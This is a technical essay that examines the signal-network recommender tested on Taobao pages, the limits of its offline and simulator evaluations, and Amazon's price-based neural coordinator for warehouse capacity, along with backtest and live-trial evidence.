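$$J_\Phi=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\alpha\log\Phi^i(\phi^i\mid s)-Q^i\bigl(s,a^{-i},\pi^i(s,\phi^i)\bigr)\bigr],\qquad\alpha=0.01.$$

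The size of $\alpha$ is easier to judge in clicks. Doubling the spread of a normal distribution adds $\log 2$, about 0.69, to its entropy. Doubling all 64 spreads in a module's signal therefore lowers that module's term by $0.01\times64\times0.69$, about 0.44. The extra noise would improve the signal network's objective if it reduced the module's discounted clicks by less than 0.44.

The printed loss for the actors has no such weight. Doubling all 118 of an actor's spreads would lower its loss by about 82, which would far outweigh any realistic number of clicks. He and colleagues give 0.01 as the weight of the "entropy terms", in the plural, so their code may use it for the actors too.

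### One training step

Suppose a user opens the page. The signal network draws a signal for each module, the actors draw their ranking weights, and the modules display their top products. The user clicks one product in the upper module and none in the lower one. The system then stores the state, both actions, both rewards and the user's new state, but not the signals, in a *replay buffer*, which holds up to a million past rounds.

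The system then draws a batch of rounds from the buffer and updates the networks for one module at a time. Say the batch includes the round just described, and the slow-moving value network gives the new state a value of 2 for the upper module. The target for the upper module's critic is $1+0.99\times2=2.98$. If the critic predicted 2.5, the update raises its estimate.

The system then updates the upper module's actor. It draws a new signal and a new action for the same user from the current networks, but keeps the lower module's recorded action. It calculates how the critic's estimate would change with each of the 118 weights, and adjusts the actor to shift those weights in the directions that raise the estimate, subject to the entropy bonus.

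The system trains the signal network with the same calculation, extended one step further back. It writes each signal as $\phi^i=\mu^i+\varepsilon\sigma^i$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard random noise, so that it can work out how a change in the network's parameters would alter the signal, then the action, then the critic's estimate. After making the same updates for the lower module, the system moves each slow copy of a value network 1% of the way towards the current version.

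### Own clicks and total clicks

Each actor learns from its own module's value, while the signal network learns from the average over modules. Under the equations, the signal network has much less power to serve the whole page, or to restrain a module that takes clicks from its neighbours, than this averaging suggests.

Module $i$'s signal appears in only one term of $J_\Phi$, the one with module $i$'s own critic. In every other term, module $i$'s action is a fixed record from the replay buffer, which no change to the signal can affect. Leaving out the entropy bonus, the pressure on the upper module's signal $\phi^1$ is therefore

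$$-\frac{\partial J_\Phi}{\partial\phi^1}=\frac1N\,\frac{\partial Q^1}{\partial a^1}\,\frac{\partial a^1}{\partial\phi^1}.$$

To increase clicks across the whole page, the training step would also have to include the effect of the upper module's action on the lower module's clicks, $\partial Q^2/\partial a^1$. Suppose giving phones more weight would add one click to the upper module and remove two from the lower one. The page would lose a click overall, but the training step includes only the upper module's gain, so it changes the signal to favour phones.

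The modules' terms still depend on the same parameters, because one network produces all the signals. Sharing parameters makes the network learn features of users that help several modules, but it does not penalise one module for harming another. A network large enough to fit each module's signal separately could minimise the average by minimising each term alone.

Either of two changes would bring the loss into line with the stated objective. Every critic could take every module's current action as input, so that each signal is credited or blamed for its effects elsewhere, or the system could train the critics on total clicks. In one definition, He and colleagues write the reward without a module index, which leaves room for a shared reward, but the target they use to train each critic contains that module's own reward.

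### The joint policy still factorises

A traffic light coordinates drivers because its two colours depend on each other: one road has green exactly when the other has red. Taobao's signals lack this link. Given the user, the system draws each module's signal from its own distribution, so the probability of a pair or larger set of signals is a product:

$$P(\phi^1,\dots,\phi^N\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^N\Phi^i(\phi^i\mid s).$$

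The probability of a combination of actions is the average over all the signals the modules might have received. Each signal appears in only one factor, so the average splits into separate averages:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\int\prod_i\Phi^i(\phi^i\mid s)\,\pi^i(a^i\mid s,\phi^i)\,d\phi^1\cdots d\phi^N=\prod_i\int\Phi^i(\phi^i\mid s)\,\pi^i(a^i\mid s,\phi^i)\,d\phi^i.$$

The right-hand side is a factorised joint policy. Each factor depends only on one module's action and the state, which every module has. After training, engineers could give each module its own copy of the signal network and let it draw its own signal. The page would behave exactly as before, with no signals passing between its parts.

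The derivation assumes that the noise is independent across the modules' signals. He and colleagues do not state this outright, but their network outputs no numbers that would link the signals, and their algorithm generates each agent's signal separately. If their code reused one draw of $\varepsilon$ for all the modules, the signals would be correlated and the product would no longer hold.

The modules' actions can still look correlated in data from many users. Both modules may show phones to phone enthusiasts and clothes to others, so a phone in one module predicts a phone in the other. That correlation comes from the user's data, which every actor has, and it disappears among visits by the same user in the same state.

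Independent choices cause trouble when several combinations are good but mixtures of them are bad. Suppose a user likes phones and headphones equally, and the best page has one of each. If two modules each flip a fair coin to choose between them, half of the pages show the same kind of product twice. Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) measured this failure in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, using simulated robots that meet in a narrow corridor, where one must wait while the other goes. They trained three existing methods on this task alone. The robots exchanged messages, but each then drew its action separately. Only about half of the joint actions were valid, and the rest were collisions or stalls.

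Vyaltsev and colleagues also prove how closely agents who choose independently can match a given pattern of joint actions. They measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The smallest possible gap is the dependence between the agents' actions that remains once all their information is known, plus the amount added when some agents lack part of that information. When every agent has the same information, as Taobao's actors do, the second term is zero. In the corridor, the remaining dependence equals $\log 2$, or one bit, the information in a single shared coin toss.

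Matching a pattern is a stricter goal than earning the highest reward. As in other team problems, a fixed plan does as well as a shared coin. Two modules that always show phones above and headphones below get the best page every time. *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* (2022) proves that, under its own training method, agents can make their actions independent without loss in any state. Factorising therefore need not lose Taobao any clicks once the modules have settled on a good arrangement. It can lose clicks while they are still choosing at random, which the entropy bonuses encourage. In describing their testing procedure, He and colleagues do not specify whether the system still draws signals and actions at random after training or switches to their means.

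### Relation to correlated equilibrium

Correlated equilibrium inspired He and colleagues, but their system generates signals differently and places different requirements on the players.

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, define a joint policy for multi-round games by letting all players use the same random sample. They call it a product policy if each player uses only its own independent part of the sample. Taobao's modules fall into this narrower class. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that agents following a correlated policy need a common source of randomness, such as a shared random seed. He and colleagues describe no such source.

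*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what this rules out. One player chooses up or down and the other left or right. Both get 1 for "up, left", 1/2 for "down, right" and nothing otherwise. A device that suggests each of these two rewarded outcomes half of the time is a correlated equilibrium, but players who randomise independently cannot reproduce it. Correlation doesn't help this team, though, because the players do better by always playing "up, left".

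The training losses also omit the obedience constraints. No term compares a module's reward from following its signal with its reward from doing something else, and He and colleagues report no test of whether a module could gain by deviating. Such a test would hold the other modules fixed, train a replacement actor for one module on that module's clicks, and check whether the clicks rose. Ordinary training does push toward obedience, since each actor is trained to raise its own module's value. But it doesn't guarantee obedience, because it adjusts each actor in small steps from its current policy, and the entropy bonus pushes the actor away from the most rewarding action.

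Even if the modules passed the test, the result would be an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In chicken, a driver who hears "yield" learns something about what the other driver has heard, and the obedience constraints depend on that. Once the state is known, a Taobao module's signal gives no further information about the other modules' signals, so the module's best response is the same whatever signal it receives. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) defines a Nash equilibrium along these lines, as a coarse correlated equilibrium that is also a product policy. *Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning Methods* (He, 2021), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the same system, claims that signals make it possible to find a better solution than a Nash equilibrium. Correlated signals can do that in some games, but Taobao's signals could at most help the modules reach a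 better Nash equilibrium than they would have found without them.

Taobao can program all the modules to use the signal, so the obedience constraints don't matter if the company counts only total clicks. They would matter if each team could retrain its own module and was judged only on that module's performance, because the team would then have reason to drop any behaviour that helped the page but hurt its module's results.

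### What the signal can still contribute

The signal gives an actor no information about the user that the actor could not work out from the state, and it cannot link one module's random choices to another's. The other ways it could help mostly involve how the actors learn.

Sharing the signal network's parameters may help modules that get few clicks. Each actor learns only from its own module's value, but the signal network learns from every module's. If clicks in one module show that users with a certain kind of history tend to be interested in discounts, the signals can carry that information to a module with too few clicks for its actor to learn this alone. Results from the whole page can influence each module in this way, though the signals carry shared knowledge about users, not the harm one module does to another.

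The signal also lets a single module behave in more varied ways. An actor without the signal draws its weights from one normal distribution, which has a single peak. Adding the signal makes the distribution a mixture of many normal distributions, one for each possible signal, so it can have several peaks. A module could then rank by discount on some visits and by brand on others, rather than using a compromise between the two on most visits.

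He and colleagues emphasise exploration. They think varied signals push the modules to try new rankings when the page has settled on a mediocre arrangement, and that a signal network can coordinate this exploration, whereas separate actors would each explore alone. A change in the signal can shift many of an actor's 118 weights together, which may produce more coherent experiments than separate noise on every weight. Because one network sets the spread of all the signals, it can also make both modules experiment more with the same users.

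The modules cannot coordinate what they try when their signals are independent. If the best arrangement requires the upper module to switch to clothes just as the lower one switches to phones, the two switches will coincide only by chance. The modules could try such joint changes if they shared the same random noise, and a common random seed would be enough to provide it.

The entropy bonus rewards variety in the signals whether or not that variety changes the rankings, so it does not guarantee experiments either. If training makes an actor insensitive to some of the 64 numbers, the network can increase the bonus by making those numbers noisier without changing the page.

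Messages between modules could do things that this signal cannot, but only if they contained something other than the user's data, which every module already has. For example, the signal cannot rule out duplicate phones, because neither the signal network nor the actors take the lists of available products as input, so none of them can detect that the same phone is in two pools. The signal can make duplicates rarer by steering the modules towards different kinds of product, but only if duplicates reduce clicks, because the reward has no separate penalty for them. The upper module could prevent duplicates by sending the lower one the identities of its three chosen products, but the lower module would have to wait for them. A filter that received both finished lists could also prevent duplicates, without any messages between the modules.

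## What the Taobao tests found and what they can show

He and colleagues tested their system with data from a Taobao page that had two modules, one above the other. The training data covers 14 days in March 2020 and has about 1.5 million records and 583,076 products. The test data has about 200,000 records from another three days. Each record lists a user's features and past clicks, the ten products each module recommended, and which ones the user clicked. The upper module received about six times as many clicks as the lower one.

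They ran one test on these logged clicks and another in a simulator. They call the simulator test "online", but no live users took part in either. They considered it too costly and risky to try so many algorithms on the real site.

### Scores on logged clicks

In the offline test, each module re-ranks the ten products it had recommended to the user, and scores well if the clicked products end up at the top. The test can only use those ten because nobody knows whether the user would have clicked anything else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Page-wise Recommendations* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2018) had used the same kind of test for a single agent that fills a whole page.

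He and colleagues report two measures. *Precision* is the fraction of a module's top $K$ products that were clicked. They do not give the value of $K$. *nDCG*, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives more credit to clicks nearer the top. The overall score is the sum of the two modules' scores, so it can exceed 1.

| System | Upper module, precision | Lower module, precision | Overall precision | Overall nDCG |
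|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2R: supervised click prediction | 0.193 | 0.047 | 0.240 | 0.238 |
| COM: agents exchange messages | 0.216 | 0.042 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| MADDPG: separate actors, all-seeing critics | 0.227 | 0.047 | 0.274 | 0.275 |
| COM with soft actor-critic | 0.292 | 0.047 | 0.341 | 0.335 |
| MASAC: MADDPG with soft actor-critic | 0.367 | 0.055 | 0.422 | 0.389 |
| QMIX: learns how the agents' values combine into a team value | 0.396 | 0.056 | 0.452 | 0.423 |
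| MASAC plus signal network | 0.440 | 0.055 | 0.495 | 0.448 |
| MASSA: the same plus an entropy bonus for signals | 0.555 | 0.060 | 0.615 | 0.516 |

Adding the signal network to MASAC raised overall precision from 0.422 to 0.495, and the entropy bonus raised it further to 0.615. Changing the training method to soft actor-critic raised MADDPG's precision from 0.274 to 0.422, about twice the gain from the signal network, but lowered QMIX's from 0.452 to 0.353.

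These gaps are too large to be explained by which records happened to be in the test set. With 200,000 records, the standard error of an overall precision score is at most about 0.002. Training the same system twice could produce larger differences, but He and colleagues report no repeated runs for the offline test.

Some of the printed numbers are also doubtful. One version of the system uses plain concatenation instead of the attention network that weights a user's past clicks. The published paper gives this version a precision of 0.447 and an nDCG of 0.485, but the preprint has these numbers reversed. The full system's two overall scores may also be swapped, because a chart of offline scores at different entropy weights has a precision axis labelled only up to 0.50 and an nDCG axis labelled up to 0.6, which fits the full system only if its scores are reversed. In that case, the entropy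 bonus raised precision by between 0.02 and 0.07, depending on whether the scores without the bonus are also swapped, rather than by 0.12. The full system would still have the best scores.

### Why re-ranking cannot test coordination

Let $c^i_j$ be 1 if the user clicked product $j$ in module $i$, and 0 otherwise. The overall precision for one record is

$$\frac1K\sum_{j\in \text{top}_K^1}c^1_j+\frac1K\sum_{j\in \text{top}_K^2}c^2_j,$$

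where $\text{top}_K^i$ is the set of products that module $i$ ranks highest. The clicks are fixed in the log, so the upper module's ranking has no effect on the second term. Suppose the user clicked a phone in the upper module and ignored a similar one below. If the upper module now ranks its phone last, a real user might click the lower one instead, but the log still shows no click there.

The best score for the page is therefore the sum of the best scores the modules can reach separately. Coordinating the rankings, whether through signals or messages, cannot improve on that, so the low scores of the two message-passing baselines don't show that messages coordinate modules less well than signals do. The signal network's gain came entirely from the upper module, whose precision rose from 0.367 to 0.440 while the lower module's stayed at 0.055, so the network seems to have helped one module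 learn a better ranking.

This may not have required several cooperating agents. Ranking products by their true probability of a click gets the most clicks on average, and supervised learning can estimate that probability directly. Yet the supervised baseline scored 0.240, well under half of the full system's score. Although He and colleagues tuned their baselines, a gap this large suggests that supervised learning could have done much better with the data.

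Labarca, Parra and Toro Icarte (2024) studied a similar puzzle in *On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation*. They prove that an optimal reinforcement learning policy cannot outperform an optimal supervised predictor in tests of predicting a user's next item. Yet adding a reinforcement learning loss to a standard network raised the share of purchases that appeared among its top five suggestions from 16.0% to 19.2%. When they replaced this loss with a much simpler one, which trained the network to predict how many items the user had already interacted with, the share rose to 19.8%. The extra loss apparently helped the network represent the user's history, and little of the gain came from learning a policy.

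The offline test also cannot measure how a new ranking would change what the user does next. The system learns to maximise discounted clicks over many rounds, but the test scores each record separately. This problem is common in the field. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2023) found 24 papers that evaluated reinforcement learning recommenders offline, and 22 of them tested only how well the system predicted the user's next recorded interaction. *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation* (Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile, 2019) distinguishes predicting what a user will do from measuring whether a recommendation changes it.

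An analyst could detect effects between modules from logged data if Taobao had randomised the rankings and recorded the probability of showing each page. The analyst would give more weight to logged pages that a new system would be likely to show. But when two modules vary at once, few logged pages would exactly match the new system's choices in both. If the old system had a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the new system's top three products in each module independently, only 1 page in 10,000 would match, or about 20 in a test set of 200,000 records.

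### What the simulator adds

The simulator is a neural network that takes the user's data and all six products on the page, three from each module, and predicts the probability of a click on each product. Unlike the offline test, it can represent how one module affects clicks in the other. Each module chooses from the 2,000 products with the highest click rates in its pool, which together account for about 90% of the clicks in the data.

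The full system again had the best overall scores, averaged over ten runs. It and the version without the entropy bonus improved similarly at first, then levelled off at about 20,000 training steps. The full system began to improve again at around 30,000 steps, and its ten runs finished with similar scores. The version without the bonus improved more slowly and its final scores varied more, which He and colleagues attribute to runs getting stuck on different mediocre policies. They tried entropy weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and 0.01 did best both offline and in the simulator.

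This is good evidence that noisy signals can help training escape a plateau. The evidence depends little on how closely the simulator resembles real shoppers, because the simulator only has to be hard enough for training to get stuck.

The evidence for coordination is weaker. In the simulator, the lower module did slightly better without the entropy bonus, while the page as a whole did much better with it. He and colleagues interpret this as the lower module giving up a little performance to improve the page's. But they also note that users tend to ignore the lower module when the upper one shows good products. An upper module that had become better at attracting clicks would therefore take some from the lower one even without coordination. The training losses make this explanation more likely, because they give neither a module's actor nor its signal credit for clicks elsewhere on the page.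 In the offline test, where one module cannot take clicks from another, the bonus improved both modules' scores.

Any conclusion about real pages depends on the simulator's accuracy. He and colleagues report that the simulator was over 90% accurate overall on test records not used in training, and conclude that it "can accurately simulate the real online environment". *Recommendations with Negative Feedback via Pairwise Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes almost the same statement about an earlier simulator with "overall 90% precision". Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, warn that researchers often copy flawed evaluation methods from earlier papers without questioning them.

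Accuracy is a poor measure when clicks are rare. *CTR Prediction on Alibaba's Taobao Advertising Dataset Using Traditional and Deep Learning* (2025) analyses 26.6 million Taobao ad displays from 2017, of which users clicked 5.14%. *Large-scale Causal Approaches to Debiasing Post-click Conversion Rate Estimation with Multi-task Learning* (2019) gives similar rates for Taobao's recommendations, with 3.4 million clicks on 84 million displays in one dataset and about 0.6 billion on 11.5 billion in another. At a click rate of 5%, a program that always predicts "no click" is 95% accurate but is no help in choosing between rankings.

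He and colleagues do not report the click rate in their own data, and it may be higher. Each module displays three products. If $K$ is also 3, their offline scores imply that users clicked at least 8% of the recorded products. Always predicting "no click" would then be at most 92% accurate on those products. The click rate for the six displayed positions could be higher still, so the simulator may predict better than this baseline, but the accuracy figure does not establish that it does. A more useful check would compare predicted and actual click rates, especially for the lower module's products when the upper module's products change.

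A simulator that is accurate on logged pages can still mislead on new ones. The modules train in the same simulator that scores them, so they score higher when they find products whose appeal it overestimates. Suppose 2,000 products all have a true click rate of 5%, and the simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest estimate will be about 8.4% on average, and a module that picks that product will seem to have found an unusually appealing one. Deffayet and colleagues call this the optimizer's curse, and warn that agents may exploit a click model's errors on pages unlike those in its training data.

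The logs are also biased, since they record clicks only on products that the old system showed. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020) designed a simulator that corrects for this bias. He et al. do not describe such a correction.

### Controls for the signal network

He and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.422 and 0.495 to the signal network, because it is the only difference between the two systems. But the network adds another set of layers for processing the user's data, 64 more inputs for each actor, a source of noise, and parameters that both modules share. Only the shared parameters relate to a common coordinator. The actors already have the user's data, so extra layers inside each actor could in principle do the same processing.

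He and colleagues do not report a control that matches the signal network's size. One such control would give each module a private network as large as the signal network and train it only on that module's value. If this version performed as well as the one with shared signals, the gain would come from the extra capacity or noise, and sharing would be unnecessary. Another control would replace the signals with random numbers that do not depend on the user, to test whether noise alone is enough. A third, which would need no retraining, would give the actors signals meant for other users and check whether their rankings get worse. If the rankings did not get worse, the actors would have learned to ignore what the signals contain.

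Even with these controls, the offline test could only show whether the network improves separate rankings. To measure coordination on a real page, Taobao would have to randomly assign live users to the versions and count clicks across both modules.

### Later work on whole pages

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or live test of the signal network. Two surveys from 2021, *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* and *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems*, describe the network among multi-agent recommenders. Later researchers have mostly dropped the assumption that modules must act separately, and let one model arrange the page.

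The simplest approach leaves each module's list unchanged and only orders the modules. *Page-level Optimization of e-Commerce Item Recommendations* (2021) does this for a product page by scoring each module on its own. It notes that the task becomes an ordinary ranking problem if the modules do not affect one another.

There is some evidence that lists on the same page affect each other's clicks. *A Bird's-eye View of Reranking* (Xi, Dai and colleagues, 2022) analysed logs from an app store whose page combines several lists. The click rate for an app in one position varied with the category of the app next to it in a neighbouring list, about as much as with the category of the adjacent app in its own list. More distant apps made less difference. Shared tastes could explain part of this pattern, because someone who sees games in two lists may simply like games.

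Their system re-ranks all the lists together, using the items in every list and the distances between them. Unlike Taobao's signal network, it therefore has information about which products are available elsewhere on the page. But every module must send its candidates to a central model and wait for the result.

In *Learning Generative Ranking Policies for Whole-Page Optimization*, Qiu, Hua and colleagues (2026) at Meta fill the page one position at a time. At each position, training compares candidates by the scores of the complete pages they lead to. A phone that attracts clicks but makes the rest of the page less attractive can lose to a product that looks worse by itself. On an artificial benchmark with a known best page, this method came closer to the optimum than the alternatives they tested. *Towards Efficient Whole Page Ranking with One-Pass Inference* (2026) also uses a central model,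 but saves time by running the computationally heavy comparison of items and positions only once per request.

Whole-page systems can show much smaller gains in live tests than offline. In *PageLLM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to generate pages, with separate rewards for the whole page and for the placement of individual items. On Amazon review data, the model improved nDCG by up to 46.8%. In a week-long test on a commercial shopping search engine with over 10 million users, it raised the click-through rate by 0.14% and the value of sales by 0.44%. The two tests used different data and measures, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Such small live gains can still be worth a lot to a large shop, but they give little reason to expect the signal network's 46% offline gain in precision over MASAC to carry over to Taobao's live pages.

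## Backtests at Amazon: prices as the shared signal

Taobao's modules have to learn what their signals mean, but a price already means the cost of using something that others also want. Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, use prices to coordinate purchasing at Amazon. Many products share a warehouse and compete for its storage space and for the labour that handles arriving stock (inbound capacity). Each product has its own buying policy, which decides how many units to order. A central network, the *neural coordinator*, forecasts a price for each resource from the state of the whole warehouse and its capacity limits. Each policy then uses those prices to choose its order independently.

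In this system the signal carries information that the agents lack. A buying policy receives only its own product's data and the prices, so it cannot determine how full the warehouse will be. Taobao's actors, by contrast, receive the same user data as their signal network.

### A price for two products

Suppose one more unit of the first product is worth $10-q$ when the retailer has already ordered $q$ units, and one more unit of the second is worth $8-q$. Without a limit, each policy orders until another unit is worth nothing, which gives orders of 10 and 8. The warehouse has room for only 10 units in total. If each policy must pay a price $\lambda$ per unit, it stops when the next unit is worth $\lambda$, and the orders exactly fill the warehouse when

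$$(10-\lambda)+(8-\lambda)=10,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=4.$$

The orders are then 6 and 4, with a total value of 66, compared with 65 for an equal split. No division does better, because the next unit of either product would add the same value, 4. One more unit of space would also be worth roughly 4 to a retailer thinking of renting it.

Each policy must be charged the price as well as receive it as an input. If the coordinator announced a price of 4 but charged nothing, the best order for each product would stay the same. A price therefore differs from the suggestions in a correlated equilibrium, which don't change the players' payoffs. The system can subtract the charge from the reward that each policy learns to maximise, so no money has to change hands.

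A coordinator could find the same price by exchanging messages with the policies. It would announce a price, collect each policy's intended order, and raise the price if the total exceeded the warehouse's capacity. Starting at 0 and adding a quarter of the excess each round, it would announce 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and so on towards 4. Every round requires a reply from every policy. A network that predicts the price avoids these rounds, but it has to predict the policies' responses correctly. If it used $6-q$ as the second product's value, it would set a price of 3, and the policies would order 12 units, 20% more than the warehouse can hold.

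### How the relaxation separates the products

In the full problem, let the reward $R^i_t$ be the revenue from product $i$ in week $t$ minus the cost of its orders. Let $I^i_t$ be the product's stock, $J^i_t$ the number of units arriving, and $w^i$ and $u^i$ the storage and inbound capacity that each unit uses. The retailer aims to maximize expected total reward, subject to limits $K^1_t$ on expected storage and $K^2_t$ on expected arrivals. Because all the products share these limits, the problem is too large to solve directly.

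*Lagrangian relaxation* replaces each limit with a price. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i,t}R^i_t+\sum_t\lambda^1_t\Bigl(K^1_t-\sum_i w^iI^i_t\Bigr)+\sum_t\lambda^2_t\Bigl(K^2_t-\sum_i u^iJ^i_t\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

Once the prices are fixed, the terms $\lambda^1_tK^1_t$ and $\lambda^2_tK^2_t$ are constants that no order can change. The rest is a sum with a separate part for each product:

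$$R^i_t-\lambda^1_t w^iI^i_t-\lambda^2_t u^iJ^i_t.$$

Each policy can maximise its own part without information about the other products. The outer minimisation sets the prices, raising a resource's price if the products would overuse it and lowering the price to zero if some of the resource would be left unused.

### Learning from prices found in hindsight

Retailers usually set such prices by *model predictive control*. Software forecasts demand, simulates the coming weeks, searches for prices that would keep stock within the limits, and repeats the process as new information arrives. But a learned buying policy also uses data such as product page visits, selling prices and costs, so the software would have to simulate all of these together to predict the policy's orders. The neural coordinator predicts the prices without simulation, mostly from totals across products, such as stock, orders,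 arrivals and forecast demand.

Eisenach and colleagues describe a training loop with four steps:

1. Draw a sequence of capacity limits, and run the buying policies through historical data using the network's current prices.
2. For each week of the run, search for the prices that would have kept the policies within the limits over the following weeks. The search can use the demand that actually occurred.
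3. Add each state, its limits and the prices found to the training data, and fit the network to all the data collected so far.
4. Repeat with a new sequence of limits.

The repetition matters because one mistake changes the situations the network must price later. If it sets the price too low, the warehouse may be overfull a few weeks later. Training data from well-priced runs alone would contain no such weeks, so the network would have no examples of how to recover. The loop adds the states that the network's own errors produce, with the right prices for them. Eisenach and colleagues took this idea from DAgger, an algorithm for training a network to imitate an expert.

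Their experiments used an approximation to this loop. Because their simulator is differentiable, they could calculate how a small change in prices would alter orders and stock, and adjust the network without searching for prices in hindsight. The loss for each week is

$$\alpha\bigl(\tilde I_t-K^1_t\bigr)_+^2+\alpha\bigl(\tilde J_t-K^2_t\bigr)_+^2+\kappa\lVert\lambda_t\rVert_1+L_t,$$

where $\tilde I_t$ and $\tilde J_t$ are total storage and arrivals, and the subscript $+$ means that only an excess over the limit counts. The third term discourages prices higher than necessary. The last, $L_t$, penalises the gap between this week's prices and the network's earlier forecasts of them. Buyers need reliable forecasts because an order may take weeks to arrive and will use capacity at later prices.

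The loss has no term for profit, so the network learns to meet the limits while keeping prices low, which helps profit only indirectly. But the loss does measure the combined effect of the network's signal on all the products, whereas Taobao's training step scores each module's signal only by that module's clicks.

### The backtest and its results

A *backtest* runs a policy on historical data to estimate how it would have performed. Amazon has many products to test on but only one history of capacity limits. Eisenach and colleagues therefore generated artificial limits from step functions, which jump as real capacity does when it comes online or goes offline. They trained on 250,000 products from the US store between June 2017 and February 2020, and tested on 250,000 products from May 2022 to May 2023, with 100 sampled sequences of limits. They tested only a storage limit and treated every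 unit as taking up the same space.

The comparison system combined model predictive control with a *base stock* policy, which orders enough to bring a product's stock up to a target level. The results below are for runs that began with stock on hand and in transit. Rewards are relative to the base stock policy without capacity prices.

| Buying policy | Capacity prices from | Mean excess over limit | Weeks over by more than 10% | Reward |
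|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | none | 31.4% | 42.2% | 102.1 |
| Learned | neural coordinator | 2.4% | 10.7% | 100.7 |
| Base stock | none | 26.5% | 38.7% | 100.0 |
| Base stock | model predictive control | 5.3% | 17.6% | 99.1 |

In weeks when at least one of the policies would have reached 90% of the limit without prices, the learned system still exceeded the limit by more than 10% about 20% of the time, and the base stock system did so 33% of the time. Eisenach and colleagues note that many of the sampled limits were much tighter than real ones, because a retailer so short of space would build more. Runs that started with an empty warehouse gave similar results, with a mean excess of 1.9% for the learned system and 4.8% for the base stock system.

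The two systems differ in both the buying policy and the source of prices, so the table cannot separate the effects of the two. Without any prices, the learned policy's reward was already 2.1 points higher than the base stock policy's. Adding the neural coordinator lowered the learned policy's reward by 1.4 points, while adding model predictive control lowered the base stock policy's by only 0.9. The coordinator's advantage in this comparison is therefore that it keeps to the limits better. The reward figures also favor systems that break the limits, because the simulated warehouse accepts stock that a real one might not have room for.

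*Deep RL Dual Sourcing Inventory Management with Supply and Capacity Risk Awareness* (Liu, Liu and Eisenach, 2025) later backtested both ways of setting prices with the same buying policy. The policy was trained to order from a fast source or from a slower one that usually gives a discount. Without prices, its mean excess over the sampled storage limits was 28.9%. Model predictive control cut this to 13.3%, and the neural coordinator cut it to 3.5%. The neural coordinator also kept 99.7% of the unconstrained reward, compared with 96.9% for model predictive control. Because the buying policy was the same, this is better evidence for the coordinator itself, at least with a learned policy, whose many inputs are hard for model predictive control to simulate.

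### What a backtest can show

Replaying history works only if the retailer's orders would not have changed the demand, prices and delivery times in the record. This assumption is more plausible for a warehouse than for Taobao's click simulator, which had to predict how users would respond to pages they had never seen. Eisenach and colleagues also assume that products are independent and that changing one product's history has only a limited effect on total orders. From these assumptions, they prove that the error in a backtest's average reward per product shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of products.

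Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. A recession can change demand for thousands of products at once, so 250,000 products observed over one year provide much less evidence than 250,000 separate trials. Sampling 100 sequences of limits does not fix this, because every run replays the same year of demand. The coordinator also had each full sequence of limits from the start, but real plans for labour and space can change. Eisenach and colleagues leave tests with changing limits, and with Amazon's actual capacity history, to future work.

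The buying policies were useful in live trials, but their gains were a fraction of the backtested ones, which suggests that a backtest's figures may carry over only in part. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023) reports backtests of two learned policies, which earned 9.6% and 17.8% more reward than a simple baseline. In randomised trials against the retailer's production system, the first policy reduced inventory by 15.2% with no significant change in reward. The second raised reward by 3.5% in one trial and 2.7% in another. The production system may have been harder to beat than the backtest's baseline, so simulator error need not explain the whole difference.

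### Live use since 2024

A large online retailer already uses capacity prices in its production system, which sets them by model predictive control. Eisenach and colleagues plot these prices and describe them as "notoriously volatile". As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a live trial of prices from the neural coordinator.

The closest test comes from a later Amazon study, two of whose authors also worked on the neural coordinator. In *Ready from Day 1*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) trained one network to set prices for inbound capacity and another to predict total arrivals under given prices. They checked the second network's predictions against real operations in which the retailer had cut its inbound target by 20%. The predictions were off by 11.1% on average, or 6.9% after the researchers corrected them with early live data. The products' real response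 to prices was thus close to the simulated one. The check did not test whether the first network's prices would keep a real warehouse within its limits, which Wang and colleagues list as future work.

Their simulations also exposed a weakness in coordinators that receive only totals, because two groups of products can have the same total demand but respond differently to the same price. When the researchers shifted the mix heavily towards high-demand products, the mean excess was 8.0% for a price-setting network that used only totals and 4.0% for one that also received a summary of the mix. With the original mix, the figures were 2.0% and 1.6%. A sample of about 20,000 products was enough to set prices for 500,000.

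Other parts of this approach have moved further toward practical use. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), which leaves out constraints across products, reports a 26-week live deployment of a learned buying policy for 10,000 products. *DeepStock* (2026) reports that by October 2025 Alibaba was using learned policies for all of the more than one million product–warehouse pairs it manages. Amazon has also tried a method based on repeated exchanges between planners, and Amazon Science's *How mechanism design theory helps optimize Amazon-vendor collaboration* reports cost savings in a nine-week pilot with a manufacturer of consumer products.

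### Prices and recommended actions

A coordinator could instead recommend an order quantity for each product. In the two-product example, it would send "6" to one policy and "4" to the other, rather than "price 4" to both. It would need each product's value curve to do this, whereas setting a price requires only the total order at each price.

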